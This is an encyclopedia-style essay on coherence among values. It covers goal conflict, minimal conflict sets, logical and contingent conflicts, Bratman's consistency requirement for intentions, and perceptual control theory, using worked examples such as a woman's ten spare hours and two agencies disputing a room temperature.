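# Coherence among values: conflict between goals, mutual constraint, and the regress of values that depend on values

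## What a value system is, and why coherence concerns the relations within it

Coherence among values is how well the things a person or institution cares about fit together. The subject belongs to philosophy and decision theory, and it arises because almost everyone cares about more than one thing. A government wants low unemployment and also clean rivers. A parent wants to be at home in the evenings and also wants to pay off the mortgage. Money and time spent on one goal are not available for the other, so each value limits how far the agent can realise the rest. Philosophers ask what makes a set of values coherent and what has gone wrong when it is not. They also ask what supports a value that someone holds only because of some other value.

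A *value* is something an agent cares about, and it gives her reason to prefer some outcomes to others. Someone who values her health has a reason to prefer a week with enough sleep to a week without it, but this does not yet tell her what to do on a particular day. A *goal* is a value turned into something to achieve, such as running regularly, so that she can later judge whether an outcome meets it. The *target* is the set of outcomes, or the level of some variable, that would satisfy the goal, such as three runs a week. Institutions also have goals and targets. Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, gives the example of the United Nations' goal of improving maternal health, which had the target of cutting the maternal mortality ratio by three quarters. Many conflicts appear only when someone sets a target, since three runs a week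 may conflict with many more things than caring about one's health does.

A *preference* ranks one outcome above another, as when someone would rather have tea than coffee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, the notion is central to both moral philosophy and decision theory. Preferences differ from values in that a preference compares outcomes all things considered, while a value is one of the considerations. Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, point out that a person can prefer heavy metal to classical music while granting that classical music is better in harmonic complexity. Harmonic complexity is one of the things she considered in forming her overall preference.

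An agent's *feasible set* contains the outcomes she can bring about. Someone with a single free Saturday can repaint the kitchen or visit her sister in another city, but the outcome in which she does both is outside the set. A *constraint* is a condition on which combinations of values, goals or actions an agent can accept together. In another of Edvardsson Björnberg's examples, the present rules of the Roman Catholic Church prevent anyone from being both a cardinal and married. Other constraints count against a combination without ruling it out. A promise to be home for dinner counts against a late meeting in this way, and a theorist can represent this by giving the constraint a weight.

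An agent's *value system* is her values and the relations among them. These relations include *support* and *conflict*. One goal supports another when achieving the first makes achieving the second easier or more likely. Goals conflict when no feasible outcome achieves all of them or, in a graded sense, when achieving one makes another harder to achieve. A goal can support one goal and conflict with another. For example, becoming a successful lawyer may help a person gain the standing she wants among her peers but leave her without the evenings she wants with her family.

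### Ten hours and three goals

Suppose a woman has ten spare hours a week. She wants to train for a profession, care for her father and play in an orchestra, and each needs five hours a week. She gives *t* hours a week to training, *c* to care and *o* to the orchestra. Her feasible set consists of all non-negative values of *t*, *c* and *o* for which *t* + *c* + *o* ≤ 10. Her targets are *t* ≥ 5, *c* ≥ 5 and *o* ≥ 5.

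She can meet any one goal and have five hours left over. She can also meet any two, using all ten hours. She can train and look after her father (5, 5, 0), train and play (5, 0, 5), or look after her father and play (0, 5, 5). Meeting all three requires *t* + *c* + *o* to be at least 15, so she is five hours short however she divides her time.

If she gives up any one of the three goals, whether the orchestra, the training or the care of her father, the other two fit together. So if a goal is at fault whenever removing it solves the problem, all three are at fault. She may well think that her father matters most and the orchestra least. That is a good reason to drop the orchestra, but it doesn't show that the orchestra is a faulty goal, because a goal can be reasonable and still be the least important of the three.

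She can also escape the conflict while keeping the same three goals and the same targets. Her employer might shorten her working week by five hours. Or her father might turn out to enjoy sitting in on rehearsals, so that the same five hours count as both playing and keeping him company, and ten hours are then enough. Since the incoherence can come and go while every goal stays the same, it must lie in the relations among the goals, given what she is able to do, rather than in any one goal by itself.

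Edvardsson Björnberg notes that three goals can conflict as a set even when no two of them conflict, but she confines her analysis to pairs. That simplification is sensible for many purposes, but it would miss the conflict among this woman's goals. Ten goals form 45 pairs and 968 larger combinations, though nobody has to check them all. If one outcome meets all ten goals, it also meets every selection from them, so it makes sense to check the whole set first. If no outcome does, checking smaller combinations can show which goals conflict.

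Beliefs can have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not. Philosophers call this failure of a person's attitudes to cohere structural irrationality, and they distinguish it from a failure to respond to the reasons one has. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should give up, but they can agree that he should not hold both. Similarly, the woman's friends may disagree about whether she should leave the orchestra but still agree that she cannot fit fifteen hours into ten.

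The two cases differ, though, because one can see that Ravi's beliefs clash without knowing anything about his circumstances, whereas somebody has to count the woman's hours to see that her goals conflict. Fullhart and Martinez's account helps explain this difference. They hold that a set of attitudes is coherent just in case there is a logically possible world in which every attitude in the set is satisfied and the agent still has the psychology described. A belief is satisfied when it is true, and an intention when the agent carries it out. Suppose the woman wrongly believes that she has fifteen free hours. There is a possible world in which she is right about this and does all three things, so her attitudes cohere. Her goals still conflict, because the feasible set contains only what she can actually do. If she counts correctly, sees that she cannot do all three and still intends to, her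 attitudes are incoherent as well.

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, deny that an incoherent set can be free of faulty members. They hold that when attitudes are structurally irrational in combination, the agent's reasons are guaranteed to count against at least one of them. This is plausible for contradictory beliefs, since evidence can hardly be sufficient both for a claim and for its negation. It is much less plausible for goals. Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, imagines someone who intends to heal from a deep trauma, intends not to smoke, and has good evidence that she cannot heal without smoking. Her reasons permit each of these attitudes, but they cannot all succeed. Kiesewetter replies to cases of this kind that a person who keeps intentions she will not carry out is liable to waste resources,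 which gives her a reason against keeping them. This has some force, since the woman with ten hours may pay for a course and a cello and then have no time for one of them. But her reason is only against keeping all three goals, and she can comply with it by dropping whichever she likes. So even if Kiesewetter is right about waste, he has not shown that any particular goal is at fault.

### Can one goal be incoherent alone?

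One objection is that a goal can be impossible to achieve even if it conflicts with no other goal. If a man's only goal is to draw a round square, that goal seems completely incoherent.

Edvardsson Björnberg illustrates logical conflict with two goals: to drink ten glasses of water every day, and to abstain from drinking H₂O. Someone could join the two with "and" and call the result a single goal, but nothing of substance would change. The round square has the same form. It is easy to produce a round figure or a square one, but no figure is both. This is best treated as a limiting case in which there is only one goal but still two conditions that have to fit together.

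The same answer works for a related objection about beliefs. John Broome suggests that a belief of the form "*p* and not-*p*" is structurally irrational on its own, and Fogal and Risberg mention in *Coherence and Incoherence* that some philosophers allow such cases but think them rare. Broome's suggestion is compatible with the claim that coherence is relational, because the single belief has two parts that contradict each other. The relations that matter for coherence hold among the conditions under which attitudes would be satisfied, and one attitude can have several such conditions.

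Running a marathon in half an hour is better called an unattainable goal than an incoherent one, because it involves no contradiction even though nobody can do it. Edvardsson Björnberg lists attainability among the criteria for a rational individual goal, along with precision, evaluability and the power to motivate, and she treats coherence separately, as a criterion for the system. She concedes that the boundary is not perfectly sharp, because how attainable a goal is often depends on what else the agent is trying to do. The orchestra is attainable for the woman until she commits ten hours to her father and her training. Those commitments make the orchestra unattainable, whereas the marathon is unattainable regardless of the runner's other commitments. It is hard to see what it would mean for a goal with no parts to be incoherent.

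### What a value rests on

Besides asking whether the woman's goals fit together, one can ask why she has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives the example of asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good that their needs be satisfied, and perhaps that is good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually one is inclined to answer that something just is good. Something has *instrumental value* when it is valuable because it helps bring about something else of value, as a bus ticket does, and *final value* when it is valuable for its own sake, as an afternoon with an old friend may be.

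Many writers say "intrinsic" where they mean "final". Christine Korsgaard argued for keeping the words apart, since a thing might be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things. Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which she takes to be good for its own sake because of the role it plays in our lives. Something can also be both a means and an end. People exercise for their health, and some of them would go on exercising even if it did nothing for their health. The regress argument concerns whether every chain of "why is that good?" has to end in a final value. The usual view is that it does, but the philosopher Monroe Beardsley disagreed.

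We can therefore ask two kinds of question about a value system. Questions of fit concern what happens when the agent pursues her goals together. Questions of dependence concern what she holds each goal for. The two are easy to confuse because a means normally supports its end, but Edvardsson Björnberg gives an example that separates them. A government wants to protect biological diversity in the North Sea, and as a means to this it sets the goal of drawing up action programmes for endangered species. It then finds that it can do so only by hiring specialised marine biologists, which helps with another of its goals, lowering unemployment among professionals. The programmes support the employment goal, but the government did not adopt them to reduce unemployment.

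A goal can also depend on another without supporting it, although Edvardsson Björnberg classes the relation of means to ends as a kind of support. On her definition, one goal is a means to another if the agent adopts it for the sake of the other, and agents can be wrong about what will serve their purposes. She describes a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes. It therefore aims to raise the percentage of sex crimes that it solves, and to raise that percentage it aims to strike from its list any that it has not solved within three weeks. The department has the last goal because of the first, but striking cases from the list doesn't solve any crimes.

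A person can have good reasons for each of their goals without being able to achieve them all, and can also have achievable goals without a good reason for any of them. Suppose that the woman with ten hours values her profession, her father's company and the orchestra each for its own sake. She can then say why she pursues each one without appealing to any further value, but she is still five hours short. Suppose also that a man works evening shifts only to pay for his car, and keeps the car only to get to those shifts. His goals support each other, and he can meet both every week for as long as the car lasts. But he can explain why he wants either one only by mentioning the other, so he seems to have no reason to want the pair. More time would solve the woman's problem but not his. He needs a reason to want one of the two apart from the other, such as a liking for driving to the sea on Sundays.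 Philosophers disagree about whether a circle of this kind is always a defect, and checking that his goals are jointly achievable won't settle the question.

The two questions are distinct, but the answer to one can change what an agent should do about the other. Suppose the woman is training only because a better wage would pay for help with her father. If her present employer offers her that wage, she can give up the course at no loss and spend her ten hours on her father and the orchestra. If she values the profession for its own sake, she still has to divide those hours among all three after the pay rise.

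## When goals conflict: targets that cannot all be met

To state exactly why the woman with ten spare hours cannot achieve all three of her goals, it helps to treat each goal as a set of outcomes. Let *F* be the agent's feasible set. Let *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on up to *T*ₙ be the targets of her *n* goals, where *T*₁ contains every outcome that would satisfy the first goal, including outcomes she has no way of bringing about. Her goals do not conflict if at least one outcome belongs to *F* and to every target:

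*F* ∩ *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂ ∩ … ∩ *T*ₙ ≠ ∅

Here ∩ stands for the elements that sets have in common, and ∅ for the empty set. The goals conflict if no outcome belongs to all of these sets.

A young seminarian might want to be a cardinal and also to be married. One target contains every outcome in which he is a cardinal, and the other contains every outcome in which he is married. The targets overlap, since the idea of a married cardinal is not contradictory. But under the Church's present rules no outcome in the overlap is feasible, so his goals conflict if he wants to be both at the same time. They do not conflict if he only wants to have been each at some point in his life, because the Church ordains widowers. He could marry young, lose his wife and later become a cardinal, though he could hardly plan for this.

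### Minimal conflict sets

Suppose the woman with ten hours also wants to send her sister a birthday card. Her four goals conflict, because no feasible outcome meets them all, but the card doesn't contribute to the conflict. A *minimal conflict set* excludes such irrelevant goals. It is a set of goals that conflict but would no longer conflict if the agent gave up any one of them. Training, care and the orchestra form such a set, because the three together need fifteen hours and any two need only ten. Adding the card makes the set no longer minimal, because she would still be five hours short if she gave up the card.

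The same idea deals with unattainable goals, such as running a marathon in half an hour. If a runner with that goal also wants to learn Spanish, no feasible outcome meets both goals, but it would be odd to say that the two goals conflict. The marathon goal is a minimal set by itself, so it makes sense to keep the word "conflict" for minimal sets with at least two members.

Every finite collection of conflicting goals contains a minimal conflict set. To find one, the agent can go through her goals one at a time, striking out a goal if the others still on the list conflict without it. There may be several such sets. Suppose the woman takes up Italian, which needs six hours a week. Italian and any one of her three original goals would together take eleven hours, more than she has, so she now has four minimal conflict sets: Italian paired with each original goal, and the original trio. To end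 the conflict by giving up goals, she must give up at least one from each set. She can drop Italian and one other goal, or keep Italian and drop the other three. Dropping only the orchestra would not be enough, since Italian would still conflict with both her training and the care of her father.

It follows from the definition that adding a goal never removes a conflict, because any outcome that met the larger set of goals would also meet the original ones. For the same reason, removing a goal never creates a conflict. So once the woman knows that her three goals conflict, she needn't check any larger set that contains them. Widening the feasible set or loosening a target can remove a conflict but never create one, because any outcome that met all the goals before is still available and still meets them.

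When adopting a new goal seems to resolve a conflict, it is a wider feasible set that resolves it. The woman might adopt the further goal of winning a promotion and find that her new salary allows her to work fewer hours, but an inheritance would have done the same without a new goal. New options can also seem to create conflicts, but any new conflict is due to goals that have changed along with the options. Edvardsson Björnberg observes that a means can create new ends: someone may invent a genetic technology to reduce a disease, and people may then form goals involving biological weapons.

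### When is it enough to compare goals in pairs?

Comparing goals two at a time is sometimes enough to find every conflict. Suppose a man wants to serve Sunday lunch between 12:00 and 1:30 so that his father can nap afterwards, between 12:30 and 2:00 so that the roast is neither raw nor dry, and between 1:00 and 2:30 so that his sister's train has arrived. Any two of these periods overlap, and all three overlap between 1:00 and 1:30.

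When every target is an unbroken interval on one line and every two targets overlap, all of them share at least one point. With time intervals, the one that opens last overlaps the one that closes first, so the latest opening time is no later than the earliest closing time. Any moment from the latest opening to the earliest closing lies in every interval, because all of them have opened and none has closed before then. The argument works for any number of intervals, and for prices or distances as well as times.

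Goals that are compatible in pairs may still conflict as a group when one of the targets has a gap in it. Suppose the father can come on Friday or Saturday, the sister on Saturday or Sunday, and a cousin on Friday or Sunday but not Saturday. Any two of them can have lunch together, but no day works for all three.

It also fails when the goals concern more than one quantity. Each of the woman's targets is an unbroken interval, such as five or more hours of training, but the three intervals lie on different lines, one for each activity, and the ten-hour limit links them. Eduard Helly's theorem, discovered in 1913, gives the general rule for convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. In *d* dimensions, if every *d* + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets share a point, then they all do. On a line *d* is 1, so it is enough to check pairs, as with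 the lunch. The woman's outcomes have three dimensions, so one may have to check sets four at a time.

In her case one does have to. Her three targets and her feasible set are four convex sets. Any three of them share an outcome, but no outcome belongs to all four. For instance, the three targets share (5, 5, 5), and the feasible set shares (5, 5, 0) with the targets for training and care.

Helly's theorem is of limited help to someone with many goals, because each new activity adds a dimension. If she had ten hours and eleven goals that each needed one hour of a different activity, she could achieve any ten of them but not all eleven. So checking every group of a fixed size, whatever the size, will not always reveal a conflict.

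### Where conflicts come from

Two goals can conflict because no outcome would meet both, or because the agent cannot reach any outcome that would. Edvardsson Björnberg calls a conflict logical (or analytical) when there is no possible world in which both goals are achieved, and contingent when it is due to circumstances. She thinks that logical conflicts are rare within one person, since people don't adopt such goals together, but that they do arise between people and between parts of an organisation. For example, Hamish wants to remain a bachelor until next year, and his mother wants to marry him off before the end of this one. Similarly, the Swedish National Food Administration had the goal of lowering the temperature in food-handling premises from 8 °C to 4 °C for hygiene, while the Swedish Work Environment Authority wanted to raise it to 12 °C to protect the workers' health.

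A room cannot be at 4 °C and 12 °C at once, so the two agencies' targets cannot both be met. The values behind the targets may still be logically compatible, since the food could perhaps sit in chilled cabinets while the workers stood in a warmer room. An agent whose goals conflict logically may therefore still have options if she is willing to return to her values and set different targets.

Edvardsson Björnberg sorts the circumstances behind contingent conflicts into resources, laws and traditions, and a residual category, "general factual influencers". Stuart wants to buy an expensive couch and pay next month's rent, but he doesn't have enough money for both. The seminarian can't both marry and become a cardinal because the Church's rules forbid it. Someone who wants to be visibly drunk twenty-four hours a day and become a skilled violinist can't do both because of how alcohol affects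 the human body. In each case, achieving both goals is possible in principle but lies outside the feasible set. The classification is useful mainly because it indicates what would have to change for both goals to be met. Stuart would need a loan, the seminarian would need a reform of Church law, and the aspiring violinist would need a body that alcohol affected differently.

Whether a conflict is logical or contingent depends partly on how an agent describes her goals. Suppose Stuart has £900, and the couch and the rent cost £900 each. If he wants the couch and wants to pay the rent, the conflict is contingent, because it arises from a shortage of money. If he wants to pay for each in full out of that £900, the conflict is logical, and a loan would not help because the goals rule out using borrowed money. It is usually better to describe a goal without building one's present circumstances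 into it, because otherwise one may overlook ways of achieving everything one originally wanted.

Edvardsson Björnberg also distinguishes hard conflicts, which allow no reasonable trade-off, from soft ones, which do. A council that can afford either a football field or an ice-hockey rink faces a hard conflict, because it gains nothing by spending half the money on each. A council that wants to improve its neglected care for the elderly and renovate its playgrounds faces a soft one, because it can spend more on the care and less on the playgrounds. Hard conflicts need not be logical, since the field and the rink conflict only because the council cannot afford both. The seminarian's conflict is also hard, because no one can partly become a cardinal.

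The set definition classifies both of the council's problems the same way, because the council cannot meet both targets in full in either case. Distinguishing them also requires knowing how much it is worth to meet a target partly, which a set of satisfactory outcomes does not show. The woman's father may be glad of two hours a week even though she aimed for five, whereas the conductor may have no use for a cellist who misses every other rehearsal. If training for fewer hours is also worthwhile, she might play for five hours, train for three and spend two with her father.

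Goals can also conflict when it is possible to achieve both. Edvardsson Björnberg suggests that conditional probability may be useful for defining this kind of conflict, which comes in degrees. Goal *A* would then conflict with goal *B* when achieving *A* makes the agent less likely to achieve *B*, or p(*B* | *A*) < p(*B*). Suppose a student has a 60% chance of finishing a marathon, a 50% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of doing both. If he finishes the marathon, his chance of passing is 0.2/0.6, or about 33%, down from 50%.

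A drawback of this definition is that it always makes conflict mutual. The inequality holds exactly when the chance of achieving both goals is lower than the product of their separate chances, which here is 30%, and the order of the goals doesn't matter. If the student passes the exam, his chance of having finished the marathon is 0.2/0.5, or 40%, which is also lower than before. But running may make him too tired to study, while studying has no effect on his running. In that case, passing the exam is a sign that he ran less, but studying for it didn't cause him to run less. He needs to know what his choices will cause, so the probabilities are at best a rough guide to which goal interferes with the other.

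### Consistent relative to what?

The set definition makes conflict depend on what the agent can do. Holger Rosencrantz defends a view of this kind in *Properties of Goal Systems* (2008), which Edvardsson Björnberg cites as an exception to philosophers' general neglect of the relations among goals. Rosencrantz argues that the consistency of a goal system and conflict are both relative to the decision situation, specifically to the alternatives the agent faces.

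Suppose a parish priest and a pope both want a certain bishop to become a cardinal and to marry. Nothing the priest can do would bring about both results, but the pope can change the rule that cardinals may not marry. If consistency depended only on the content of the goals, the priest's goals would be as consistent as the pope's, and this would hide the fact that the priest cannot achieve both of his.

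Rosencrantz also treats conflict as a relation between subsets of a goal system, not only between single goals. This fits the case of the woman with ten hours, where training and care together conflict with the orchestra, although no two of the three goals conflict.

He adds that consistency, as a condition of rationality, is stronger than some writers have claimed. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a much weaker definition in 1980, though she was writing about moral rules. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, reports her proposal that rules are consistent if there is at least one possible world where people could obey all of them in every situation that arises. She wanted to show that a consistent moral code can still produce dilemmas. If a teacher has promised to meet a student and comes across an accident victim on the way, she can't both keep her promise and help.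 The rules about promises and helping are still consistent, because there are possible worlds in which no such accidents happen.

If Marcus's test were extended from rules to goals, it would in effect detect logical conflicts but not contingent ones. The seminarian's goals would pass, because there is a possible world in which the Church allows cardinals to marry. The woman's goals would also pass, because there is one in which she has fifteen free hours. The goals of the person who wants to drink ten glasses of water a day and to abstain from H₂O would fail.

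McConnell objects that this kind of consistency does not help someone who faces a dilemma. A criminal defence lawyer must keep her client's disclosures confidential, but she must also be candid with the court, which includes reporting the client's perjury. She could meet both obligations in a world where clients never lied under oath, but that does not help her decide what to do about a client who has. McConnell concludes that philosophers who want to exclude dilemmas must want a theory that is not only consistent but also never recommends incompatible actions. His objection does not refute Marcus's claim, since she was asking whether a code with dilemmas must be inconsistent and did not offer her definition as a guide to action. It does show that Marcus's definition is the wrong one for agents who want to know whether they can achieve their goals.

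Marcus's definition also has a problem as an account of rules. A code could have one rule that requires a lawyer to tell the court if a client commits perjury and another that forbids it. Nobody can follow both rules when a client commits perjury. Yet in a world without perjury nobody breaks either rule, so they seem to be consistent by Marcus's definition. One could repair the definition by requiring the possible world to contain occasions on which each rule applies. The two perjury rules would then be inconsistent, while the lawyer's actual duties would still be consistent, since she can have confidences to keep and questions to answer candidly without any client committing perjury.

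This difficulty points to a difference between rules and goals. A person can obey many rules by avoiding the situations where they apply, but usually can't achieve a goal that way. A man who never marries breaks no marriage vows, but he fails if his goal is to be married.

Charles Hamblin's account of rules lies between those of Marcus and Rosencrantz. *Normative Inconsistency* (Payette, 2017) explains that Hamblin pictures the future as a branching tree of steps the agent might take, and treats a code as a list of illegal steps. An agent is in a *quandary* when every step open to her is illegal. Some codes never lead to a quandary whatever the agent does, while others allow her to avoid one only if she picks the right sequence of steps.

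The lawyer's code may well be of the second kind. If she can decline to put a client on the stand when she expects him to lie, she can avoid the quandary, but only before he testifies. Marcus's definition doesn't distinguish the situations before and after he testifies, because the code is the same in both. If we looked only at the lawyer's present alternatives, we would find no conflict on the morning of the trial and miss the one she is about to face. Agents can make the same mistake about their goals. The woman faces no conflict in the week she joins the orchestra if her course doesn't start until the autumn. It is therefore often better for the feasible set to contain whole courses of action over months or years, not just what the agent can do today.

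### Intentions and desires

The philosopher Michael Bratman requires that an agent's intentions be jointly achievable if her beliefs are true. He calls this "strong consistency", and it is normally more demanding than Marcus's definition. The seminarian knows the Church's rule. He becomes a married cardinal in some possible world, but not in any world where his beliefs are true, so he violates Bratman's requirement if he intends to be both married and a cardinal.

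Because Bratman's requirement depends on beliefs, it can differ from the set definition in either direction. If the seminarian wrongly believes that the Church has abolished its rule, he can intend to marry and to become a cardinal without violating the requirement, but his goals still conflict. A married man who wants to become a deacon might believe that all Catholic clergy must be celibate. The Church ordains married men as permanent deacons, so his goals do not conflict. But if he intended to be ordained and stay married while believing this to be impossible, he would violate the requirement. In unusual cases the requirement is even more lenient than Marcus's definition. Someone who has never learned that water is H₂O might intend to drink one and avoid the other without violating the requirement, because his beliefs don't rule out doing both.

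So the set definition is right for finding out whether an agent can achieve her goals, and Bratman's requirement is better for judging how well she has planned with the information she has. If a friend who knows more about Church law corrects the seminarian's beliefs, the seminarian may have to change his plans.

The requirement applies to intentions and not to desires because a person who intends to do something has committed herself to doing it, while merely desiring it involves no such commitment. Edvardsson Björnberg points out that it makes sense to say "I desire to visit the city hall tonight, but I won't", whereas "I intend to visit the city hall tonight, but I won't" is normally nonsense.

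Bratman's theory of planning explains why this commitment matters. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, which applies the theory to machines, summarizes his view that an agent with limited time and attention uses her intentions to narrow down what she has to think about. If she intends to cook pasta on Saturday, she needs to get the ingredients, and by default she ignores options that don't fit her plan. She may reopen the question if something changes. For example, someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical might reconsider when a favourite artist announces a concert at home in Washington.

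Suppose the seminarian intends both to marry and to become a cardinal. Since he intends to marry, he should ignore any option that would keep him celibate, including ordination. Since he intends to become a cardinal, he should ignore any option that involves marrying. Together, the two intentions rule out every way of carrying out either one. If he does not notice this, he may buy a ring and also apply for ordination, and one of the two will be wasted.

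Desires do not have this effect. If he merely desires both, he can keep considering both options and ask which he wants more. He needs both desires to make the comparison, so a rule against conflicting desires would prevent him from considering the question properly. Edvardsson Björnberg accepts that he may still have a reason to revise them, since people with inconsistent desires tend to be frustrated.

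In 2009 Edvardsson Björnberg held that goals function in much the same way as intentions. In a later chapter, *Setting and Revising Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2016), she argues that goals typically involve a weaker commitment than intentions but a stronger one than desires. Her example is the goal of practising the violin for at least fourteen hours in a week. It typically makes no sense to say "My goal is to practise for fourteen hours, but I shall not", but "I intend to practise for fourteen hours, but I shall not" sounds even more inconsistent.

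This seems right for many long-term goals. The woman with ten hours may keep all three goals through a month when she intends to act on only two, then return to the orchestra after her exams.

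## Targets as set points: two controllers acting on one variable

The set definition lets an agent work out whether she can meet all her targets, but not what will happen if she keeps pursuing targets that she cannot all meet. The control engineer William Powers developed a theory that helps with the second question. His *perceptual control theory*, first published with two colleagues in 1960, treats a goal much like the setting on a thermostat.

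In *Perceptual Control Theory*, Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011) describe the theory's basic unit as a feedback loop. A person perceives a variable, such as the warmth of a room, and has a *reference level* for it, the warmth she intends to perceive. The *error* is the reference level minus what she perceives. The error drives her *output*, such as turning up a heater, which changes the variable in a way that reduces the error. In one demonstration, a participant uses a mouse to guide a white dot around a red rectangle. The software distorts the relation between mouse and dot, so her hand moves in an almost perfect circle while she thinks she is moving it in a rectangle. Powers and colleagues conclude that people control what they perceive and vary their movements as needed.

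The *gain* of a loop is the amount of output it produces for each unit of error. Suppose a heater warms a room by *g*(*r* − *x*) degrees, where *g* is the gain, *r* the reference level and *x* the temperature, and suppose the room would be at *d* degrees with the heater off. Then *x* = *g*(*r* − *x*) + *d*, which gives

*x* = (*gr* + *d*) / (1 + *g*)

With a reference level of 20 °C, a gain of 10 and an unheated temperature of 5 °C, the room settles at 18.6 °C. If a cold night lowers the unheated temperature by 11 degrees, the room cools by only one degree. Some error always remains because this heater produces no heat when the error is zero. A higher gain makes the error smaller, so with a gain of 50 the room settles at 19.7 °C.

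### Four degrees and twelve

The blog post *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes a definition of conflict from Powers's 1973 book. Two control systems are in conflict when they try to control the same quantity with different reference levels. One can then correct its error only if the other has an error.

The two Swedish agencies in Edvardsson Björnberg's example wanted food premises at 4 °C and at 12 °C. Suppose that each agency runs a machine in the same room, that both machines have gain *g*, and that the room would be at 0 °C with both switched off. If *u*₁ is the output of the Food Administration's machine and *u*₂ that of the Work Environment Authority's, with negative numbers for cooling, then

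*u*₁ = *g*(4 − *x*), *u*₂ = *g*(12 − *x*) and *x* = *u*₁ + *u*₂

Adding the two outputs gives *x* = *g*(16 − 2*x*), so *x* = 16*g* / (1 + 2*g*). With a gain of 10, the room settles at 7.6 °C, with outputs of about −36 and +44. With a gain of 50, it settles at 7.9 °C, with outputs of about −196 and +204. The stronger machines produce almost the same temperature with about five times the output, because the gap between the outputs is 8*g* at any temperature. As the gain rises, the temperature approaches 8 °C, which is where the premises were before either agency asked for a change.

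If the agencies agreed on 8 °C, the same two machines with a gain of 10 would again hold the room at 7.6 °C, but each would need to heat it by only 3.8 degrees. Nearly all of the machines' output in the conflict therefore goes into cancelling each other's.

When the gains differ, the general formula is

*x* = (*g*₁*r*₁ + *g*₂*r*₂ + *d*) / (1 + *g*₁ + *g*₂)

When the gains are high, this is close to the average of the two reference levels, weighted by gain. If the Food Administration had a gain of 10 and the Work Environment Authority a gain of 50, the room would settle at 10.5 °C. Powers and colleagues equate the importance of a goal with the gain of its loop, which may make the compromise look fair. But gain measures only how hard a system pushes, and an agency might push hard because it has a large budget. The compromise may also be of little use, since at 7.6 °C the food may still spoil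 while the workers are still cold.

Powers thought that conflict is most damaging between control systems that work well. His example is two people pushing on opposite sides of a swinging door. If each pushes harder for as long as the door fails to move, their efforts keep growing. Machines that worked like this would bring the room to exactly 8 °C, leaving each agency with an error of four degrees, and would heat and cool harder until one machine reached its limit. The agency using the other machine would then get the temperature it wanted. Powers and colleagues say that whether a conflict escalates depends on how the systems are organised. *Cycles of Conflict* (McClelland, 2014) develops a computational model of escalation in social conflicts.

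### What sets the reference levels?

In Powers's theory, a person consists of many loops in a hierarchy, and higher loops act by setting the reference levels of lower ones. For example, someone moves her hand to feel a button under her finger, presses the button to hear a doorbell, and wants to hear the bell because she wants Aunt Mary to open the door. Powers arrived at this idea by asking how people can move when spinal reflexes automatically resist changes in the position of a limb. He proposed that the brain changes the reflex's reference level and the reflex then moves the limb, so the brain doesn't have to overpower the reflex or switch it off.

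Powers and colleagues tentatively propose eleven levels. The lowest levels concern the intensity of sensations. The two highest are "principles" and, above them, "system concepts" such as religion or the self. In *Perceptual Control Theory as a Framework for Modelling the Function and Dysfunction*, Mansell gives loyalty as an example of a principle.

Conflict arises within a person when two higher loops set different reference levels for the same lower loop. In Powers and colleagues' example, someone wants to be a good person and thinks this requires being both firm and accommodating. If a friend asks her to overlook a broken promise, she may settle on a half-hearted rebuke. The lower loop is working properly, producing the behaviour that the combined signals specify, but both higher loops have a lasting error. Goals can therefore conflict even when they serve the same end.

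No loop stands above the system concepts to set their reference levels. The theory's nearest answer is a process outside the hierarchy. *Intrinsic variables*, such as core body temperature, have genetically inherited reference levels. When one of them strays too far from its level, *reorganisation* begins, and the control systems change at random until the variable returns to near that level. Powers and his colleagues adapted this idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It suggests that people have their highest goals because those goals belong to an arrangement that has kept their intrinsic variables near their inherited levels. That could explain why someone has a goal, but it doesn't give her a reason to have it, so it does not answer the regress argument about reasons.

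### How reorganisation is meant to end a conflict

Reorganising the lower loop does not help, because no setting of it can satisfy both higher loops. Powers and colleagues say that at least one of the higher loops has to change, either by perceiving something different or by acting through a different lower variable. The Food Administration, for example, could control the temperature of refrigerated cabinets instead of the room. If uncooled cabinets would be as warm as the room, and the heat they give out is ignored, gains of 10 bring the room to 10.9 °C and the cabinets to 4.6 °C, with outputs of about +11 and −6. Because the agencies now control separate variables, raising both gains to 50 helps them both, bringing the room to 11.8 °C and the cabinets to 4.2 °C with very little extra effort.

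Reorganisation can also change the gains, and Mansell suggests that a person may feel this as a change in her priorities. If the Work Environment Authority's gain fell from 10 to 1, the room would settle at 4.3 °C, with outputs of about −3 and +8. The agencies would still disagree, but they would no longer waste much effort opposing each other.

Because reorganisation is random and stops when errors fall, it may stop at a bad result. Powers and colleagues mention someone who wants to stay with an abusive partner for the sake of love and the children, but also wants to leave for her own safety. She would no longer be in conflict if she stopped caring about her safety. They could reply that the abuse would still disturb her intrinsic variables, so reorganisation would continue. This reply is reasonable for injuries but less convincing for goals that have little to do with the body. If a woman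 stopped being torn between honesty and popularity because she no longer cared about honesty, the change would not disturb an intrinsic variable such as her body temperature.

Psychotherapists who use the theory try to guide the process. In the "method of levels", a therapist helps the client shift attention from the immediate struggle to the higher goals behind it, on the assumption that reorganisation follows awareness. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that some of their claims about therapy are speculative.

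### What the tests show

A researcher can find out what an animal or a person is controlling by disturbing a variable and seeing whether the subject acts to cancel the disturbance. Powers and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker near some beavers. The beavers piled mud on the source of the sound, which suggests that their reference level for that noise is close to zero. In another experiment, rats that had to press a lever for all their food ate 20 to 25 grams a day, whether a gram took 20 presses or 1,000. This is good evidence of something like a set point for food, because the rats did up to fifty times the work to keep their intake steady.

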